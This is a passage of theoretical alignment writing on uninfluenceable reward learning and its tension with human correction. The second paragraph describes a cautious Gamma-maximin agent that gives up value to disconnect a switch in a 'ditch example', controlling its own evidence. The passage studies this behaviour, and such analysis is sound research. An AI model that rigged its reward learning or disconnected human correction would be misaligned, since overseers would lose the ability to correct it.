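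Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent learns what the reward function would have been if it had followed a fixed default policy, or if nobody had switched it on. It could still write itself a note about what to value, but the note would not be evidence of what people would otherwise have said. The designers have to choose the default policy and define terms such as "asking" in advance. Making the process uninfluenceable conflicts with letting people correct it, because a learning process that people can change while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

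Even if every model in a set is uninfluenceable, a cautious agent may try to control its evidence. In the ditch example, whether the plan is good is a fixed fact, and under each model of the resident, disconnecting the switch does not change the agent's expected posterior. The Gamma-maximin agent would still give up some value to disconnect it, because it is trying to prevent its own later caution.
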